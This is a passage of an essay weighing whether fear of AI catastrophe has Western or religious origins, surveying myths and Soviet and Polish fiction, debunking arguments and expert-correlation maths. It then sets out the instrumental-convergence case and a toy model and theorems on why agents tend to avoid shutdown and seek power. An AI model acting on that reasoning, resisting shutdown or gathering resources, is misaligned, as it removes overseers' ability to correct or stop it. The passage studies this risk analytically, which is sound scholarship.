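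The pestle is obeying an order that was sensible when Eucrates gave it, and his attempt to destroy it doubles the problem. Goethe based his poem about the sorcerer's apprentice on this tale, so an image in Norbert Wiener's warnings came from a pagan Syrian's story about Egypt. Wiener's genie also came from the Middle East, so ideas have spread into the West as well as out of it.

In an Indian legend, armed machines keep following a king's orders long after his death. Adrienne Mayor, a historian of ancient science, retells the legend in *Gods and Robots* (2018). It appears in the *Lokapaññatti*, a Pali text that Buddhists in Burma probably compiled in the eleventh or twelfth century. King Ajatasattu buries relics of the Buddha and sets mechanical warriors to guard them. Generations later, the emperor Ashoka wants to share the relics among his people, and the machines fight him as they would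 a thief. In one version, only a divine engineer can disable them. Nobody intended this fight, and the machines do not act out of malice, so the story is a small example of loss of control. However, the plans for the machines come from Rome, so the Indian storytellers considered the technology foreign.

### Crabs that need metal

According to Larque Press (2018), the Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov (1919–1975) was a distinguished physicist who worked at an institute of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. In 1958 he published two stories that contain much of the modern argument.

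In "Suema", whose title abbreviates the Russian for "self-improving electronic machine", an engineer builds a machine that learns by reading and can talk about what it has read. Eventually it tries to cut him open to learn how a human being works. It does not dislike him, but he built it to be curious without giving it any reason to leave him intact.

Dneprov's *Crabs on the Island* begins with a military engineer, Cookling, landing on an island less than two miles wide with his assistant, Bud. They spend three days placing heaps of iron, copper and zinc around it. Their last crate holds a metal crab with a mirror on its back that turns to face the sun. Cookling says he will test Darwin's theory. By the next morning there are two crabs, and in a 1968 English magazine version he says of the new one, "It was born during the night!"

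The crabs build copies of themselves from the metal, and the copies vary slightly. Cookling hopes to breed a weapon that would eat an enemy's tanks and guns. When the metal runs out, the crabs take each other apart, and the larger and fiercer ones survive. With little metal left on the island outside the crabs themselves, one of them kills Cookling for his metal false teeth.

The crabs are a danger to Cookling because he has metal they need, not because they hate him. Minsky's machine likewise needs the atoms in people's bodies. The story falls short of the top of the scale only because the danger is confined to a small island, though a reader can easily guess what would happen on a continent full of cars and railways. Soviet readers may not have taken it as a warning about machines. Cookling answers to the Admiralty, lies to his assistant and cares only about his weapon, so they could have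 read it as a story about Western militarism. This doubt does not apply to "Suema", in which the machine has no military purpose.

### Lem's governors and philosophers

The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem thought the usual robot rebellion story was silly, but he did not assume machines would be safe. In an essay on robots in science fiction, he said he could forgive Isaac Asimov a great deal but not the Three Laws of Robotics. He argued that an intelligent being must be able to change its own programme, so nobody could build one that was incapable of disobeying.

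In *Summa Technologiae* (1964), his book on the future of technology, Lem discusses what he called electrocracy, or government by machine. He imagines a whole society regulated by a "black box", a device whose inner workings nobody understands. It works to keep the society stable and does not seek power for its own sake. But a modern economy is so complicated that people could not foresee all the effects of the machine's decisions, and it might steer them without their noticing. By the time they saw where it was taking them, they might not be able to manage without it. This resembles the handover of decisions in Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", except that Lem presents it as a problem in engineering and politics.

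Lem's novel *The Invincible*, also from 1964, is closer to Dneprov. A spaceship lands on a planet where alien robots, abandoned long ago, have evolved by competing for energy and materials. The winners are swarms of tiny metal flies that hardly think. They have killed all the animals on land, and they wipe the memories of the human crew with magnetic fields. The flies defeat an armed ship through evolved responses to threats, without having any plans for humanity.

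In *Golem XIV*, which Lem published in parts between 1973 and 1981, the US military spends a fortune on ever more intelligent computers to plan its wars. The best of them, Golem, refuses to work on strategy because the subject does not interest it. The military passes it to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where it lectures to scientists on evolution and the limits of the human mind, and eventually it stops talking to them. Its owners lose control of it, but nobody is hurt. Golem's indifference makes it harmless to people, so Lem did not treat indifference as always leading to disaster.

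| Case | Acts on its own | Turns on people | Goals, not spite | Humanity loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moche mural | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Not shown |
| *Popol Vuh* | Yes | Yes | No, revenge | Yes, but new people follow |
| Huarochirí | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Not stated |
| Lucian's pestle | Yes | Only by accident | Yes | No |
| *Lokapaññatti* | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Suema" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
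| *Crabs on the Island* | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, but could spread |
| *Summa Technologiae* | Yes | Steers them, without attacking | Yes | Possibly |
| *The Invincible* | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, one crew |
| *Golem XIV* | Yes | No | Yes | No |

### Did they think of it themselves?

A high score on this scale is evidence against the origin claim only if the author did not get the idea from the West. When two peoples have the same idea, one may have learned it from the other, both may have inherited it from a common ancestor, or each may have thought of it separately. Historians can often tell these cases apart by looking at four things.

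The date of contact is one kind of evidence about borrowing, since ideas cannot be borrowed without at least indirect contact. Another is the history of translation, which shows what an author who knew only certain languages could have read. Shared vocabulary can reveal borrowing that the author does not mention, because borrowed ideas often bring foreign words with them. The story's mechanism also matters, especially its arbitrary details. Similarly, scholars who compare handwritten copies of a lost book learn little when two copies have the same correct word, but if both have the same odd mistake, one scribe probably copied the other or both copied from the same source.

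The American stories are old enough to predate European contact. The Art Institute of Chicago's *From Cloth to Clay* dates the Moche to between about 100 and 900 CE, at least six centuries before any Spaniard reached Peru. The written versions are weaker evidence because they date from after the Spanish conquest. According to Oregon State University's *Mesoamerican Creation Narrative*, an anonymous K'iche' author wrote down the *Popol Vuh* in about 1550, a generation after the conquest. Berrios-Campos's *La gran ceguedad de esta miserable gente* (2021) dates the Huarochirí manuscript to about 1608.

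The vocabulary of the *Popol Vuh* suggests that the K'iche' author borrowed little from the Spaniards. Before they arrive in the narrative, its only words of Spanish origin are those for God and Christianity, in a passage explaining that the author is writing under Christian rule. Other Maya texts of the period contain many more Spanish loanwords and allusions to the Bible. In Avila's account, the Christian influence is easy to separate from the story. He wonders whether the five days of darkness were the eclipse at Christ's death, but then objects that it would have been night in Peru then.

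The Soviet and Polish works are less independent of Western ideas. In 1954 a Soviet dictionary of philosophy called Wiener's cybernetics a "reactionary pseudoscience". Official opinion soon changed, and Russian editions of two of Wiener's books came out in 1958, the same year as Dneprov's stories. Dneprov might also have known about the work of John von Neumann, the Hungarian-born mathematician who explained in 1948 how a machine could build a copy of itself from a supply of parts. In 1956 an article in *Scientific American* proposed self-copying factories that would operate on a seashore and gather their own raw materials.

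The idea of machines that evolve was not new either. In Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety" (1953), an American-led army builds robots to fight the Russians. The robots repair and redesign themselves in underground factories and start killing both sides. Nobody has shown that Dneprov read Dick's story, and he may not have needed to. He names Darwin in *Crabs on the Island*, and Samuel Butler had already used Darwin's ideas to describe machines evolving in 1863. American writers could have borrowed from Dneprov only later, since "Suema" reached American readers in 1962, in a collection that Asimov introduced, and *Crabs on the Island* followed in 1968.

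The evidence of English-language influence is much clearer for Lem. As a young man in Kraków in the late 1940s, he belonged to a circle that received scientific books from North America, and he worked through Wiener's *Cybernetics* with a dictionary. He calls self-regulating systems "homeostats", the name that the English psychiatrist Ross Ashby gave to a machine he built in 1948, and he writes about amplifying intelligence, another of Ashby's phrases. Lem also read Russian, so he could have taken the evolving machines of *The Invincible* from Dneprov. His *Summa Technologiae* did not appear in English until 2013, so Bostrom's generation of writers on AI risk had little chance to learn from it.

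### Galton's problem

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor read a paper in London about marriage customs in some 350 societies. He had counted how often certain customs occurred together and argued that it was too often to be chance. Francis Galton, who chaired the meeting, asked how many of the 350 were separate cases. If a dozen neighbouring peoples shared a custom because eleven had copied it from the twelfth, Tylor had counted one event twelve times. Anthropologists still call this Galton's problem.

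Finding the same idea in several societies can be much stronger evidence that it comes to people easily if each society thought of it separately. Suppose a society has a one in ten chance of thinking of an idea unaided. The chance that three isolated societies all think of it is then one in a thousand, so finding it in all three would be a good reason to suspect that the real chance is higher than one in ten. But if two of them learned it from the third, a single invention explains all three, and its chance was one in ten.

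Quilter treats the Maya, Huarochirí and Moche stories as variants of one very old myth, which would make them one case rather than three. In both the Guatemalan Maya and Huarochirí versions, the sky goes dark, grinding stones attack their owners and domestic animals join in. Two peoples are unlikely to have arrived at this combination by chance, though any farming people might imagine its tools rebelling. The American folklorist Stith Thompson was more sceptical about such links. He thought most of the resemblances between North and South American tales were superficial and that people on the two continents had probably invented the tales separately.

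The common ancestor could be older than the settlement of the Americas. In *Genes and Myths*, Korotayev, Berezkin and colleagues found that the distribution of myths around the world matches that of certain genetic lineages fairly closely, which suggests that people took their stories with them when they migrated. Berezkin (2026) argues that early settlers brought some American tales from Asia. It is therefore just possible that the stories of the Kyoto tools and the Maya grinding stones share an origin, though nobody has shown that this story is so old. If they do, the source would be prehistoric Asia, not the West.

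It is also safer to count the modern stories by Dick, Dneprov and Lem as one case. All three wrote within about a decade of one another and could draw on Darwin and on the new research into machines that regulate or copy themselves. Those shared sources probably explain most of the agreement between their stories. With Lucian's pestle and the Kyoto tools, that makes about four independent cases, far fewer than the number of titles.

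### How much of the origin claim is left

Four cases are enough to refute the claim that only Westerners could fear their own creations. The Moche painted weapons capturing their owners, and they had no exposure to Christianity or Western stories. Dneprov and Lem also refute the claim that the modern form of the fear belongs to the English-speaking world, since they wrote about it in Russian and Polish before most people in Britain or America had considered it. They are weaker evidence against the claim that the fear comes from Christianity. Poland was a Catholic country and Russia had been Orthodox for over nine centuries, so both writers grew up among people who knew the Book of Revelation.

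However, no case is both clearly independent of the West and near the top of the scale. The American stories are independent, but they are about resentful servants, and the gods stay in charge throughout. The stories about machines that harm people while pursuing ordinary goals, and that could plausibly do so everywhere, came after cybernetics. A defender of the origin claim can fairly say that nobody is known to have reached the modern idea without cybernetics.

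But that theory, unlike the ones about Revelation and *Frankenstein*, traces the fear to a body of science, part of which Soviet scientists had developed independently. Wiener's method of predicting how a signal will change was an important part of his work on control, and Andrei Kolmogorov had published much the same mathematics in Moscow in 1941. Lem also took ideas from cybernetics that its American founders had not emphasized, such as that a machine could govern people without ever giving them an order.

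These cases are weak evidence of how common the fear was. Folklorists have recorded so many tales that anyone who looks for a revolt of objects will find one. Berezkin and Duvakin's *World mythology and folklore* lists a type of tale in which a hero arrives in a country where people live in fear of objects or plants that attack them. The hero subdues these things and turns them into what they are today. Someone with the opposite theory could collect such tales and conclude that people have always expected to master their tools.

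A fairer test would start from a fixed list of societies. In 1969 the anthropologists George Murdock and Douglas White chose 186 that were as far apart in place, time and language as possible, to reduce Galton's problem. Researchers could check each society's recorded stories for man-made things that turn on people, and count how many societies also have stories of people taming such things. If revolt stories were much more common among peoples with slaves, draught animals or a belief in a last judgment, that would support one of the theories about where the fear comes from. If they were about equally common everywhere, the fear would look more like something that occurs to anyone who depends on tools.

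## What the origin of a belief shows about its truth

Even if the origin claim were entirely true, and nobody would have feared AI without the Book of Revelation or *Frankenstein*, AI might still be dangerous. Robert Geraci comes close to deciding the question from history alone in a 2018 essay for CenSAMM, a British research centre on apocalyptic movements. He writes that the links he found between religious and robotic prophecies call the machine future into question, and adds, "After all, no apocalyptic vision of the future has yet come true".

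Geraci cautiously introduced the thought with "One might suggest", applied it to Moravec's and Kurzweil's hopes rather than to anyone's fears, and granted that measurable progress in computing is better evidence than a vision in the night. Other critics use the same reasoning against the fear of AI with fewer qualifications, and they tend to conflate two arguments. The base-rate argument is that predictions of the end have always failed, so this one probably will too. The argument from ancestry is that the prediction comes from religion and so lacks evidence, as religion does. The base-rate argument would still apply to a warning from someone who had never heard of the Bible, but the argument from ancestry would not.

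### The record of failed prophecies

Many predictions of the end of the world have failed. Robbins (2026) recalls in *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now* that Archbishop Wulfstan of York told the English in 1014 that the world was nearing its end. According to The Gospel Coalition (2025), an American evangelical website, Hal Lindsey's *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970) sold more than 35 million copies and led many readers to expect Christ's return by the late 1980s.

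Scientists' predictions of doom have failed too. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026) reports on a conference in Vienna that marked Friday 13 November 2026. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues had extended the curve of population growth and calculated that humanity would be crushed to death by overcrowding on that date. Recht's *The Doom Franchise* (2026) calls the people who fear AI a "millenarian death cult" and compares them with Paul Ehrlich, whose book *The Population Bomb* (1968) said the world would run out of food in the 1970s. In Argentina, Perfil's *El fin del mundo, otra vez* ("The end of the world, again") adds an example from AI. In 2019 OpenAI held back a language model as too dangerous to publish, then published it in full nine months later.

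Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how much weight a record of failed prophecies deserves. If something has not happened on any of n occasions, and we know nothing else, the chance that it happens next time is 1/(n + 2). After 198 failed prophecies, the next one has a 1 in 200 chance of coming true. Evidence that is ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not would raise that chance to almost 5 per cent. The record is therefore a good reason to start out sceptical, but not a substitute for looking at the evidence.

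The record of failed predictions is also less informative than it seems. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay by a student of philosophy and religion, makes both arguments against AI risk but also points out that nobody can look back on human extinction. However great the danger was, living people will find only failed predictions of extinction.

People survive smaller disasters and can count them, and the record of warnings about these is mixed. Scott Alexander, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that people have correctly foreseen mass deaths, but also that they worried too little about tobacco and leaded petrol. He argues that anyone using past panics as evidence would have to show that false alarms are more common than ignored dangers, and he doubts that anyone has. He admits that his own side reasons no better when it repeats the story of Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed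 the idea of atomic power a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

Some predicted disasters don't happen because people act on the warnings. In 1974 two chemists warned that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases out, and the worst did not happen. It would be a mistake to count the chemists' warning as a failed prophecy.

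Von Foerster's forecast failed because he extended a curve, and the population growth rate began to fall within a decade. Anyone who predicts the year of superintelligence from a trend takes the same risk, as Geraci pointed out about Kurzweil. The claim that people may be unable to correct a very capable machine has no date and does not depend on a trend. The base-rate argument is therefore stronger against predicted dates than against the possibility of losing control. It also has little to do with culture. Thomas Malthus was a clergyman, but his forecast of famine failed because farmers learned to grow more food.

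### Reasons and causes

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the example of the suggestion that Karl Marx's theory of alienation came from a painful skin disease that causes self-loathing. He argues that even if it did, a critic of the theory would still have to find fault with Marx's reasons.

In 1938 the German philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery, meaning how somebody comes to think of an idea, from the context of justification, meaning what supports it. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan illustrates the difference. He said that the goddess Namagiri showed him formulas in his dreams, and he credited her for his gift as a whole. Many of the results he sent to G. H. Hardy in Cambridge in 1913 were correct, but some of his claims about prime numbers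 were wrong. Hardy could find the errors without having an opinion about the goddess, because he could ask for proofs.

The argument from ancestry commits this fallacy if it stops at the resemblance between AI risk and Revelation. But a belief's origin is sometimes relevant. Kahane says a belief chosen by tossing a coin is unjustified, because the coin has no connection with the truth. He calls such a process "off track". Another of his examples is a doting mother who admires whatever her son does and would admire the opposite just as much.

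### Filling in the debunking argument

A debunking argument uses this idea to show that someone's belief is unjustified. Kahane states it as two premises and a conclusion, which for AI risk would read as follows.

- **Causal premise:** People believe that AI could destroy humanity because of end-times religion, robot fiction or the culture of Silicon Valley.
- **Epistemic premise:** These influences are off track, so they would have produced the belief whether or not AI was dangerous.
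- **Conclusion:** People are not justified in believing that AI could destroy humanity.

The best-known argument of this type is about morality. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) starts from the premise that natural selection has deeply influenced what people value, for example by leading them to care more about their own children than about strangers. If selection had nothing to do with moral truth, she argues, our values could be correct only by a remarkable coincidence. The alternative is that selection favoured ancestors who could perceive moral truth, but she thinks this is a poor scientific explanation. She concludes that we should reject the idea that moral truths hold independently of what anyone values.

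**The causal premise** is harder to establish than critics usually suppose. Kahane points out that every belief has irrelevant causes somewhere in its history. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but this does not count against relativity. For the argument to work, the off-track cause must explain the belief so fully that good reasons played no part. The argument fails if Marx's illness only drew his attention to something he had other grounds to believe, or if he later found good reasons and held the belief because of them.

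Someone who watched *The Terminator* and never thought about the subject again may well fit the premise. Norbert Wiener does not, because he could point to a program that had beaten its own author at draughts. Eliezer Yudkowsky hoped for superintelligence before he feared it, and he moved in much the same circles throughout, so those circles alone cannot explain both beliefs. A critic could reply that his reasons are rationalizations, a possibility Kahane also allows for. To show this, the critic would need signs that people accept weak arguments for AI catastrophe that they would reject for other conclusions. Bareis and colleagues found many bold claims with little support in academic papers on AI and extinction. This is some evidence that people do so, but it is not evidence about the best arguments.

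The epistemic premise, that the belief comes from unreliable sources, is better supported. Film studios choose plots that sell tickets, and a film in which the safeguards work is dull. Lindsey's readers treated each day's news as confirmation of his prophecies. They also heard about a "Beast" computer in Brussels that would serve the Antichrist, a story that came from a novel. The Gospel Coalition's writer grew up with prophecy charts of this kind and thinks AI warnings differ in two ways: they describe how a system might fail, and they come from the people building it. The builders' testimony is ambiguous, because they benefit when their systems seem powerful. The descriptions of failure are a better sign, because a detailed claim can turn out to be wrong.

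Revising a forecast is not enough to show that it responds to evidence. William Miller, an American farmer and preacher, expected Christ to return by March 1844, and when nothing happened his followers moved the date to 22 October. People who worry about AI can do better if they say in advance what would change their minds.

Some of the fiction is also closer to the truth than the rest. "The Monkey's Paw," for example, reflects the common experience that instructions, whether wishes or contracts, leave out things we took for granted.

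A successful debunking argument shows that a person's belief is unjustified, but Kahane stresses that it does not show the belief is false. Katia Vavova, who criticizes this form of argument in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, holds that a debunker must give us good reason to think we are mistaken. Showing that we cannot independently vouch for the source of a belief is not enough, because nobody can vouch for all their faculties at once.

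The comparison with morality fails because people can test a claim about machines against mathematics or a running program. Street argues that when we reflect on our values, we can only test them against other values, which evolution has also influenced. For the same reason, Kahane thinks debunking works best where people run out of reasons and rely on intuition.

In the debate about AI, the claims that go beyond people's reasons are mostly their numerical estimates of risk. Two people can accept the same argument that a capable system might resist correction, yet one may put the chance of catastrophe at 2 per cent and the other at 50 per cent. Temperament and the people they associate with probably explain much of that gap. A debunking argument can therefore seriously undermine the estimates, including the low ones, while leaving the argument that the danger is possible largely intact.

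### A hundred worried experts

The origin of a belief matters much more when other people's worry is itself the evidence. Most of us cannot judge the technical arguments, so we ask what the experts think. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at over 10 per cent, and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC that this was "not unreasonable". Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who thinks there is "maybe 20%" chance that misaligned AI will stop people living normally within a year. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complains that journalists have hardly asked where such claims come from, which is a fair complaint when the claims serve as testimony.

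Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its reports are true. Experts who have read the same books and talk mainly to one another are a little like those copies. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, calculated how much this kind of dependence reduces the value of the information that sources provide together.

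Suppose n experts each estimate a quantity, and their errors all have the same variance, σ². The correlation between any two experts' errors is ρ (rho). If ρ is 0, one expert's error gives no clue to another's, and if it is 1, they all make the same mistake. The variance of their average estimate is

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n.

For k independent experts it would be σ²/k. Setting the two equal and solving for k gives the number of independent experts who would be worth as much as the n real ones:

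k = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

If the errors of 100 experts correlate at 0.3, the group counts as about 3.3 independent experts (100 / (1 + 99 × 0.3) ≈ 3.3). Averaging cancels the errors unique to each expert but not the error they share, so adding more experts soon helps very little. If the correlation is ρ, a group of any size counts as fewer than 1/ρ independent experts.

| Number of experts | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
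|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

Nobody knows the right value of ρ for AI risk. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu attribute the overlap to shared data, similar training and open discussion. They cite correlations of 0.60 among thirteen *Time* magazine staff forecasting its sales of advertising pages, and of 0.76 or more in medicine, economics and sport. But these are correlations between opinions, and experts may agree because they are right. The formula needs the correlation between their errors, which can be measured only once the truth is known. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) compared experts' forecasts with what later happened. He found only modest dependence between experts in how close their central estimates came, and that agreement among experts did not predict how well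 a panel performed.

There is reason to suspect that ρ is fairly high here. Wennerberg describes the people who expect doom as a small community around the rationalist movement, which few outsiders take seriously. Career choices add a bias that the formula leaves out. People who find AI extinction absurd seldom take jobs preventing it, and people who think it nearly certain seldom take jobs building AI, so asking more people from either group would not remove the bias. Kahane mentions a similar case in philosophy. Most professional philosophers think that Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that supplies any pleasure one likes, refutes the view that only pleasure matters. Many undergraduates disagree, but few of them become philosophers.

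This gives the origin claim a legitimate use. The more completely one tradition accounts for the worry, the fewer independent opinions support it. If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3, ten experts provide as much evidence as 2.7 independent ones, and adding any number of similar experts would raise that figure by only about 0.6. Adding a single expert whose errors were unrelated to theirs would raise it by 1, if we weighted the opinions properly. Chinese regulators' opinions would be valuable as independent evidence, but the regulators took some of their evidence from American reports, so they are only partly independent.

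The same discount applies to reassuring experts. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reports two sets of forecasts that the philosopher Carissa Véliz discusses. Nine forecasters gave a 30.5 per cent chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200. In another study, 89 "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, gave a 0.38 per cent chance that it would cause extinction by 2100. The questions differ, but not by enough to explain the gap. Véliz thinks the superforecasters are probably nearer the truth, but also that the spread shows we are "clueless". If she is right about that, the forecasts of 89 people who share methods and information are weaker evidence of safety than 89 independent forecasts would be.

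The origin of an argument doesn't matter if readers can check it themselves. Anyone can assess I. J. Good's reasoning about machines that design better machines, for example, without knowing who wrote it. But most cases for AI risk also include reports that readers have to take on trust, such as what a model did in a laboratory. Those reports are more credible if other people have repeated the experiment, especially people who expected a different result.

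### Calm has causes too

In *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), the sociologist David Bloor objected that people who study science commonly explained mistaken beliefs by social pressure or self-interest, but treated correct ones as though their truth explained them. *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"* quotes his symmetry rule, which holds that "the same types of cause would explain, say, true and false beliefs".

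Calm about AI has causes too, just as fear does. Marc Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies. Japan's ministry of trade and industry spent years promoting friendly robots. Chinese workers learned from the layoffs of the 1990s that they had to adapt. If Émile Torres is right, Christian doctrine made human extinction almost unthinkable for many centuries, so a secular person's confidence that humanity will always survive may also have religious origins. Alexander makes a similar point about psychology. People may be biased towards panic, but they may equally be biased towards ignoring whatever would be frightening or expensive to deal with, and knowing that both biases exist does not tell us which to correct for.

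Bloor wanted sociologists to apply their explanations to themselves. Kahane names Marx and Nietzsche as the most famous users of historical debunking, and Nietzsche considered it the definitive way to refute a belief. The claim that a Western origin discredits the fear of AI catastrophe therefore belongs to a tradition at least as European as the fear itself, but that is no reason to think the claim false.

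The rule is about how to explain beliefs, and it doesn't imply that they are equally well supported. If an engineer says a bridge is unsafe and the mayor says it is fine, a sociologist could explain the engineer's opinion by her training and the mayor's by the coming election, but the town would still need to test the bridge to find out who is right.

### Which dangers people bother to calculate

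The strongest reply for defenders of the cultural argument is to accept that a calculation's origins do not refute it, but to say that culture decides which calculations people make. Prospect argues that the real counter-argument is about "the framing" and not the probabilities. Robbins thinks elites are obsessed with the end of the world while most people have more pressing problems. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* applies this reply to Toby Ord, who puts the risk of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 10 per cent from unaligned AI and 0.1 per cent from climate change. The essay suggests that a background religious pattern makes the AI scenario seem more compelling than it should.

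Pascal's wager shows how a person's culture can limit the options they consider, even when their arithmetic is sound. In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that we should bet on God because the possible reward is infinite and the stake is small. Denis Diderot later remarked that an imam could reason in the same way. Pascal's upbringing in Catholic France had determined which god he considered. If the wager includes several gods who each demand exclusive worship, the size of the reward no longer favours one over another.

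In 1965, Good claimed that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. Anyone who thinks the stakes alone justify stopping AI development must therefore also consider the possibility that stopping would threaten human survival. Unlike the rival gods in Pascal's wager, these two possibilities don't automatically cancel out, because one may have much better evidence than the other, and finding out requires examining the evidence for both.

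Selection can also make a danger look better supported than it is. Alexander imagines someone who says that Russia will win its war because it has good tanks. If we know the speaker was searching for points in Russia's favour, we learn almost nothing from the claim, because he was bound to find some. Clever people have spent more than twenty years looking for ways in which AI could destroy humanity, so we should expect a long list of scenarios even if the danger were small, and the list's length is poor evidence of danger. Each scenario still has to be judged on its merits, because a motivated search can find a real danger.

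The reply is most persuasive about research priorities. If culture has steered researchers towards one danger, others have probably had less attention than they deserve. Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk at Cambridge and spoke at the Vienna conference, worries most about AI making mass surveillance and inequality worse. The remedy for this bias is to study those dangers as carefully, but dropping a calculation because a particular culture thought of it first would be a mistake.

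## Do the core arguments rest on Western premises?

If the case for AI risk depended on a premise that only Westerners find plausible, the cultural argument would seriously weaken it. Jan Krikke proposed that this premise was the assumption that intelligence brings a will to dominate. The version of the case that philosophers defend is short enough to check each step for such a premise.

### The argument in steps

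The core arguments rest mainly on two claims, both of which Bostrom (2012) named in *The Superintelligent Will*. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom imagines a very intelligent machine that wants only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. He allows a few exceptions, such as that a very simple mind might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and that a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

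Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would tend to seek the same means, such as survival and resources. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, had already described tendencies that advanced AI systems will have unless somebody counteracts them. Bostrom finds the word "drive" misleading. Nobody feels a drive to fill in a tax return, he points out, though people with all sorts of goals do it to stay out of trouble. He lists five means that would serve almost any goal:

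- **Survival.** An agent that still exists next year can go on working towards its goal.
- **Keeping the same goals.** An agent that stops caring about sand will count less of it.
- **Greater intelligence.** Better decisions usually bring a goal closer.
- **Better technology.** It turns the same materials into more of what the agent wants.
- **Resources.** Matter, energy and computing power are useful for nearly everything.

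A modest goal would not necessarily limit what an agent does. A machine that had to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring equipment to recheck the count, provided that checking did not interfere with anything else it cared about. But none of the five tendencies is a universal law. A sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself and digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs.

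Predicting disaster from these claims requires some further assumptions, which Tarsney (2025) sets out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* The combined argument is roughly as follows.

1. An agent can be extremely good at finding means to its ends, whatever those ends are.
2. For most ends, it helps to survive, to keep the same goals, and to gain abilities and resources.
3. So a very capable agent will tend to seek these things, unless its particular goals give it a reason not to.
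4. Its makers cannot be confident, before they put it to use, that they have given it such goals.
5. An agent far more capable than people could take control from them, or kill them, while seeking these things.
6. So building such an agent could lead to loss of control, and perhaps to human extinction.

"Goal" here means only an outcome the system acts to bring about. The steps do not include consciousness, resentment or a wish for freedom. Tarsney defends only the part about convergence and is unsure how hard it will be to give AI systems good goals.

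### A machine that can switch itself off

A small example shows where the tendency to survive comes from. Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or keep running and later choose among k other outcomes. We don't know what the agent wants, so we draw a score for each of the k + 1 outcomes independently from the same distribution, with no ties. The agent chooses the outcome with the highest score.

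Every outcome's score is drawn in the same way, so each outcome has the same chance, 1/(k + 1), of scoring highest. Shutting down is therefore best with probability 1/(k + 1), and carrying on is best with probability k/(k + 1). If carrying on leaves three outcomes to choose from, that is 75 per cent, and with nine it is 90 per cent. The agent usually carries on because most of the outcomes it might want are available only if it does, not because it wishes to live.

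Two changes to the example show what this result depends on. In the first, the designers make shutdown attractive by fixing its score at 0.9, while the other scores are still random numbers between 0 and 1. The agent carries on only if at least one of the k other outcomes scores above 0.9, which has probability 1 − 0.9ᵏ. In the second, all the scores are random again, but an agent that carries on gets one of the k outcomes at random instead of choosing.

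| Other outcomes (k) | Random scores | Shutdown fixed at 0.9 | No choice after carrying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 27% | 50% |
| 9 | 90% | 61% | 50% |
| 99 | 99% | over 99.9% | 50% |

Careful design protects the off switch well when the agent has few alternatives but hardly at all when it has many. The effect disappears if continuing to run doesn't give the agent a choice.

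### Shuffling the rewards

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a much more general result of this kind. They worked with Markov decision processes, which are simplified worlds with a fixed number of states. At each step the agent takes an action that moves it to another state, sometimes partly by chance, and each state has a set reward. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that gets as much reward as possible.

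They took any set of rewards, shuffled it among the states in every possible way, and compared how many of the shuffled versions favoured each course of action, so they did not need to assume that rewards are drawn at random. In the small example with k = 3, suppose the agent's actual scores make shutting down its favourite outcome. If we shuffle those scores in every possible way, the top score lands on shutdown in only a quarter of the arrangements, and the other three quarters favour carrying on.

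Their main theorem concerns an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited time. Suppose one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, meaning that relabelling the states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one. Then at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards among the states make it optimal to end up in the larger set as in the smaller. Such agents therefore tend not to settle in any one particular state, and they tend to avoid shutdown because it is a state they can never leave. In Pac-Man, the game ends when a ghost catches the player, and for most ways of rewarding the game's states it is best to avoid the ghosts, even though hardly any of those rewards resemble the real scoring.

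The theorem makes strong assumptions. The world has finitely many states, and the agent sees all of them and behaves perfectly, which trained systems rarely do in complicated settings. Irregular chance events can break the symmetry between the sets of outcomes. Counting every shuffle equally also ignores designers' efforts to choose good rewards. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that rewards which don't encourage bad power-seeking may be hard to specify. Their warning that such agents would generally stop us from switching them off is an extrapolation from the theorem. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) removes the requirement of perfect behaviour and extends the result to many ways of making decisions.

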